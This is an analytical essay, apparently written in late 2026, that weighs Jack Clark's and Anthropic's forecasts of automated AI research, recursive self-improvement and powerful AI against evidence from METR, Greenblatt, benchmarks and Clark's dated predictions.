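The same reply argued that limits on chips, memory and electricity would slow progress. This is a better argument against a rapid chain of ever more capable models than against Clark's forecast, which requires only one successor. Cost is still a problem for the forecast, because a company has little reason to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run with nobody in charge.

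In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt recalled giving about a 25% chance, at the start of that year, that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. He later lowered this to about 15%. In April 2026, a month before Clark's essay, he raised it to about 26% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He counts research as fully automated if firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. Clark's definition is stricter in allowing no human help, but his system would count even if it worked much more slowly than a human team.

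Greenblatt had become more optimistic about AI's abilities partly because of his own experiments. On software projects whose results were easy to check, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. They could keep testing and correcting their work, so individual mistakes mattered little. On a difficult AI research task, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, because they were bad at finding ideas and deciding which ones to pursue. He thought that AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks, and that at the current rate AI would take at least several years to match the research taste of the best human experts.

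This is the best evidence against Clark's 60%, because Greenblatt tested the ability that the benchmarks mostly leave out. He also reported that Cotra, whose 100-hour forecast Clark had cited, gave a median estimate of early 2030 for when AI would become more valuable than people in AI research, which is a weaker milestone than full automation. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which proved too low at Anthropic.

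Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, did not dispute the date. MindStudio's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark* quotes him as responding, "Then you'll die with the rest of us." He compared controlling such an AI to running the type of nuclear reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, which had a design flaw that was disastrous under unusual conditions. He objects to building the system at all, which is not a reason to raise or lower the 60% estimate.

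### What Clark and Favaro wrote in June

Clark and Favaro's essay for the Anthropic Institute, published on 4 June, does not include the 60% or any other probability of full self-improvement. They wrote that it was "not inevitable" but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and their timeline of AI development labels the stage when AI builds its own successors "20XX?". They judged Claude's code to be roughly as good as that of Anthropic's own staff and expected it to be better within the year. They noted that METR's time horizon had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. If that continued, in 2026 AI might manage tasks that take people days, and in 2027 tasks that take them weeks.

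They described three possible futures. In the first, which they thought unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development while people keep setting the direction and judging the results, and they thought the evidence pointed to this one. In the third, AI builds its successors by itself, which they called plausible if it acquires the kind of ingenuity that transforms a field. This sounds less confident than Clark's 60%, though the second future could be a stage on the way to the third.

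Favaro and Clark had better evidence about research judgement than Clark had offered in May. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, with access to the rest of the session, compared their suggestions with the researchers' choices. Claude Opus 4.5 beat these poor choices 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

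They also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They admitted that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told *Scientific American* that such figures were evidence of a helpful technology rather than "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were joining a "hype train".

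The timing added to the suspicion. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only a week earlier, and that some observers thought it was stirring up excitement. Anthropic did stand to gain, but if it wanted to excite investors, leaving out Clark's 60% forecast was odd. Favaro and Clark also supported creating the option of a verified international pause in frontier AI development. If governments and companies ever used that option, Clark's forecast could fail because of the pause rather than any limit of the technology.

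### Whether Clark changed his mind or his target

The May 2026 essay does not mention Anthropic's earlier forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. The two forecasts can conflict even though one is about powerful AI and the other is about automated AI research. If powerful AI must be able to do virtually all AI research, as Greenblatt reads the term, it can't be more likely to arrive by a given date than automated AI research.

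Clark gave automated AI research a 30% chance of arriving in 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. If we spread the 30% evenly over the year, about 8 percentage points fall by the end of March and 15 by the end of June. The chance of powerful AI by early 2027 should then have been no more than about 10%. That is much closer to Greenblatt's 6% than to the probability above 50% that he took Anthropic's "we expect" to mean.

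Anthropic's definition of powerful AI allows it to ask for clarification, whereas Clark's forecast of automated AI research rules out human involvement. A model might therefore be a brilliant researcher and still need people to approve its budget or settle a question. This is a possible reason to reject Greenblatt's reading and keep the earlier forecast, but it could explain only part of the difference between the two forecasts, and probably not most of it. Clark's stated reason for waiting until 2028 was that AI still lacked creativity, and it is hard to see how a model without creativity could be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

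Clark's new target is narrower and has a number attached, but that doesn't explain his lower confidence. It is harder to tell whether he changed his mind, because he had never given a probability for the earlier date. In May 2026 he said he was reluctantly becoming convinced that AI would automate AI research, and a month later he said that progress in coding had surprised him. Neither statement suggests that he had pushed his expectations back by a year or two. He may never have believed the company's forecast as firmly as his words to Politico, "will be built", implied. Of his main 2025 statements, only the "could be buildable" in his written testimony to Congress fits easily with the numbers he gave a year later.

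## How the forecasts had fared by December 2026

Clark gave a lecture at the University of Oxford on 20 May, sixteen days after his 60% forecast, and published it in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). He made five dated predictions about the world in the lecture but gave no probability for any of them.

| Deadline | Prediction |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | AI is good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" to advancing science and potentially to the spread of bioweapons. |
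| April 2027 | A team of people and an AI system makes a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize. |
| November 2027 | Companies run by AI earn tens of millions of dollars. Several companies that combine people and AI earn hundreds of millions or billions. |
| April 2028 | Two-legged robots begin to do useful work alongside human tradespeople. |
| December 2028 | AI systems can design their own successors without help. |

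The December 2028 prediction repeats the 60% forecast without the percentage. Earlier in the lecture, Clark said such a system could come "within the next two years, and possibly sooner", which would mean by May 2028.

Only the biology prediction had come due by December, and it came true. By October, Clark was reporting that researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch and that drugs designed largely by AI were in trials. But "highly relevant" is such a low standard that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had arguably met the scientific half of the prediction years before. AI was still unreliable at practical laboratory work. In SciUniverse, a test in which models operate a mostly automated laboratory, the best model completed 45.3% of the tasks.

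The Nobel prediction runs until the end of April 2027, but nobody will be able to score it then, because Nobel committees usually wait years before recognizing a discovery. AI's best results of 2026 were in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. Some of the laboratory science in Clark's newsletter that autumn was much more modest. In one project, a researcher and a team of AI agents looked for magnetic materials for semiconductors. They designed one compound that may be hard to make and found another in a paper from 1999. Clark thought it was a good demonstration but not "a meaningful result in itself".

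Clark did not explain how little human involvement a company must have to count as autonomous. The nearest evidence is FrontierML, a test in which AI agents can spend up to $200 on data and computing power for 21 machine-learning tasks. Clark reported in *Import AI 482* and the issue before it that, with the full $200, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the average score by 58.8 points and a human researcher raised it by 66.1. So agents can spend small sums almost as well as an expert when someone else has defined the job. A company also has to find customers, which FrontierML does not test.

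Clark's prediction about robots that assist tradespeople runs until April 2028. In December 2026, general-purpose models still lacked the physical understanding and speed that such robots need. On questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether more books would fit in a bookcase, people scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 53.6%. On tasks where the world keeps changing while the model thinks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 36% of the time, although models that reason at length got closer to 70% or 80% when the tasks paused while they thought. Robot makers can use faster, specialized systems, so these scores are only weak evidence against the prediction.

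### The claim that the singularity has begun

On 17 October 2026, Clark told the IMF's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. He meant a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He took the idea from earlier writers such as Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would make progress much faster.

Clark drew his evidence from three fields. In mathematics, people had used AI to propose solutions to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In biology, he cited the viruses and the drugs. In robotics, AI was increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment remotely. He thought it profound that a single model could do most of this work. He also cited test scores, including the best result on FrontierMath,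 which had risen from 2% in November 2024 to 94%.

His most striking example was TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 theoretical physics problems that were unpublished, so the model could not have read about them. GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the organizers looked into its apparent mistakes, the model maintained that its answers were correct, and in several cases the physicists then found subtle errors in their own. It finished with 49 out of 50. That score may be slightly too high, because rechecking only the answers where the model and the experts disagree can raise the score but not lower it.

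All of this is evidence of what AI can do, but the claim of a singularity is about speed, and Clark gave no measure of how fast science as a whole was moving. In the same lecture he said that the pace of science "will speed up" in the coming years, so by his account the singularity could have begun before science as a whole sped up.

That makes the claim much harder to test than a forecast with a date. Clark's May forecast will have been wrong if no AI can train its successor by the end of 2028. A claim that something "has begun" has no such deadline, and a slow year could be counted as part of the early stages. The claim also depends on which people have to keep up, and with what. Almost any surprising news can seem to confirm it. In November, Clark's "symptoms of the singularity" included a new startup that planned to run biology experiments ordered by AI models, but a business plan is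 not evidence that science has sped up.

Clark did suggest something measurable when he wrote that mathematicians might spend tens or hundreds of times longer understanding machine-written papers than the machines spent producing them. A rising ratio would support his claim, but AI can also help people catch up. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

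### A $44 trillion economy

Clark also told the IMF that the US economy could reach $44 trillion by 2030. This was the most extreme of several scenarios from Anthropic's economists. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026) gives the figures in 2025 prices. With no extra boost from AI, the economy grows by about 2% a year to $33.5 trillion. A modest boost raises that to $34.1 trillion, a substantial one to $36.3 trillion and the extreme one to $44.4 trillion.

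The extreme scenario requires AI to be able to do a broad range of tasks by itself and businesses to adopt it quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) calculated that the economy would have to grow by roughly 10% a year for four years. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) quoted Clark as admitting that the figure "sounds very outlandish", but he said it followed from the technology continuing to improve.

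It doesn't follow from that alone. Clark warned that new drugs are of little use if only a handful can go through trials, and he thought the world had too few laboratories for the research AI would make possible. These are reasons to doubt that the second condition will hold even if the first does. He also gave no probability, so an economy of $36 trillion in 2030 would not prove him wrong. Other forecasters expect much less change. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about 80% of the people in each group it questioned expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026.

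### Whether powerful AI had arrived

By December 2026, the period in which Anthropic had said it expected powerful AI had begun. In mathematics, AI now met Amodei's standard of being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and results on TheoPhysEval suggested it was at least close in theoretical physics. But Amodei's standard covered most relevant fields, and his examples included writing novels and difficult software. In late November, Mowshowitz wrote that AIs were still "remarkably bad" at writing. ProgramBench tests whether a model can rebuild a program when given a working version and its documentation. Every model scored zero when the test came out in May. By the autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 had rebuilt 18.5% of the programs perfectly, and 70.5% well enough to pass more than 95% of the checks.

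Powerful AI must also work alone for days or weeks. The best example is a system from the company Physical Superintelligence that runs an Anthropic model. On the third day, it completed a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. At another company, Resolution, a researcher worked with AI agents to write a 112-page plan, and one agent then directed others for about a week while they turned a large piece of mathematics into a computer-checked proof. In both cases people chose the goal and software checked every step, but most work that takes a week has no such check.

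AI fell short on two of the other properties. A remote worker has to join live conversations and react to changing screens, but models were still too slow for much of that. Amodei also wanted a system that could control laboratory equipment, but the best model failed more than half of the tasks in SciUniverse.

Clark told the IMF that running millions of copies depended on having enough computing capacity, and in May he had expected computers to be in very short supply for at least the next few years. Copies can already work together, though with some loss of efficiency. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that putting ten times as many agents on one problem achieves only as much as giving a single agent three to five times the computing budget.

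No model had all of these properties, so powerful AI had not arrived. Greenblatt's July 2027 cut-off for judging the forecast was seven months away.

### How much AI had sped up Anthropic

The best evidence on automated AI research came from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

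The estimate depends a good deal on method. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. But Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

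The report gives less support to Clark's December 2024 prediction that progress would be faster in 2025 than in 2024. METR treated March 2024 to October 2025 as a single period with one rate of progress. If that is accurate, progress at Anthropic clearly accelerated only in the last months of 2025. METR thought causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration at that time.

Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Some of that evidence suggested the pace might still be increasing. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, described unusual alarm among AI safety researchers, linking to a post by Greenblatt as an example.

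METR also found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. That rules out automated AI research in 2026, as Clark expected in May. But Anthropic's employees told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. Its public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below double and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those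 models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's caution in public counts against the suspicion that it always exaggerates its progress.

By early November, Anthropic had also added a warning to the document it filed to sell shares to the public. The company said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). Companies list many risks in such filings, partly because investors can sue over any they leave out, so "may" commits Anthropic to very little. "Imminently" is less routine, and METR's findings make it believable.

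### Greenblatt's milestones

What AI could do without help was well behind the milestones that Greenblatt had worked out for 2026. The time horizon of about 12 hours that Clark cited in May roughly fits the March milestone, success at tasks that take an engineer a day. The June milestone was two-week tasks. If the horizon kept doubling every four months after May, it would have reached only about 40 hours, or one working week, by early December. Greenblatt would halve that figure to allow for the messiness of real engineering. The December milestone was AI that could do virtually all research engineering, which is hard to reconcile with what METR found at Anthropic.

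Greenblatt seems to have been right about how much AI could do alone but too cautious about how much it would speed up progress. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration to 1.9 times the old pace, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had estimated that engineers would need to work ten times as fast to have that effect, and he had expected them to work only about 1.75 times as fast in December. The tenfold figure shouldn't be taken literally, since AI may also be helping researchers choose experiments. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times the old pace, AI alone made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

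### Creativity and Clark's new date

In May, Clark had said he did not expect automated AI research in 2027 because he doubted that AI was creative enough. The autumn's mathematical results partly address that doubt. He had complained that no machine insight had replaced AlphaGo's Move 37 in ten years, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis surely does. Clark told the IMF that scientific breakthroughs are a test of creativity, and that an AI able to make them should be able to apply the same creativity to AI research.

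The argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to AI research. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, and a computer can check a proof. An AI company choosing which ideas to pursue has no such agreement about which are worthwhile and no comparable way to check its choice.

TasteVal, a test by P-Zero Research, comes closer to measuring the missing skill. It gives a model a problem in AI development and scores how well it designs experiments and learns from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than a baseline drawn from 24 experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The models' scores had doubled every three months since December 2025. This is much better evidence than Clark had in May, when AI's research judgement seemed to be improving slowly. But the testers chose the problems, so the results don't show whether a model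 can choose a good problem itself.

TasteVal led Clark to change his forecast. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) wrote on 12 October that he now thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027, whereas before he had thought 2028 more likely. His May numbers had in fact given each year the same chance, about 30%. He gave no new percentage, and his wording could mean anything from slightly over 30% to more than half for 2027. Even a 50% chance, spread evenly over the year, would leave only about a 25% chance by the end of June, so the revision does little to support the forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. In the November issues he repeated that the singularity had begun but did not add a probability.

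Others changed their forecasts in the same direction after METR's report. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, now expected AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027. Mowshowitz took the possibility seriously but thought that many people had changed their forecasts too much. He argued that if AI does not do so in 2027, forecasters who gave an early date a real chance should lose some but not all of their credibility.

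In 2024, Clark predicted that by about late summer 2026 Chinese companies would get more out of their chips than Western laboratories. That deadline has passed, and the prediction still can't be settled. In one recent test of AI models at tuning software for Huawei's chips, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

Most of the important deadlines have not yet passed. The deadline for powerful AI is early 2027, or July 2027 on Greenblatt's lenient reading, and the deadline for the Nobel-worthy discovery is April 2027. Clark also expects companies run by AI and near-perfect scores on ProgramBench by the end of 2027, and he now thinks automated AI research is more likely to become possible that year than in 2028. His robot forecast runs to April 2028, his 60% forecast to the end of 2028, and his forecast of a $44 trillion economy to 2030.
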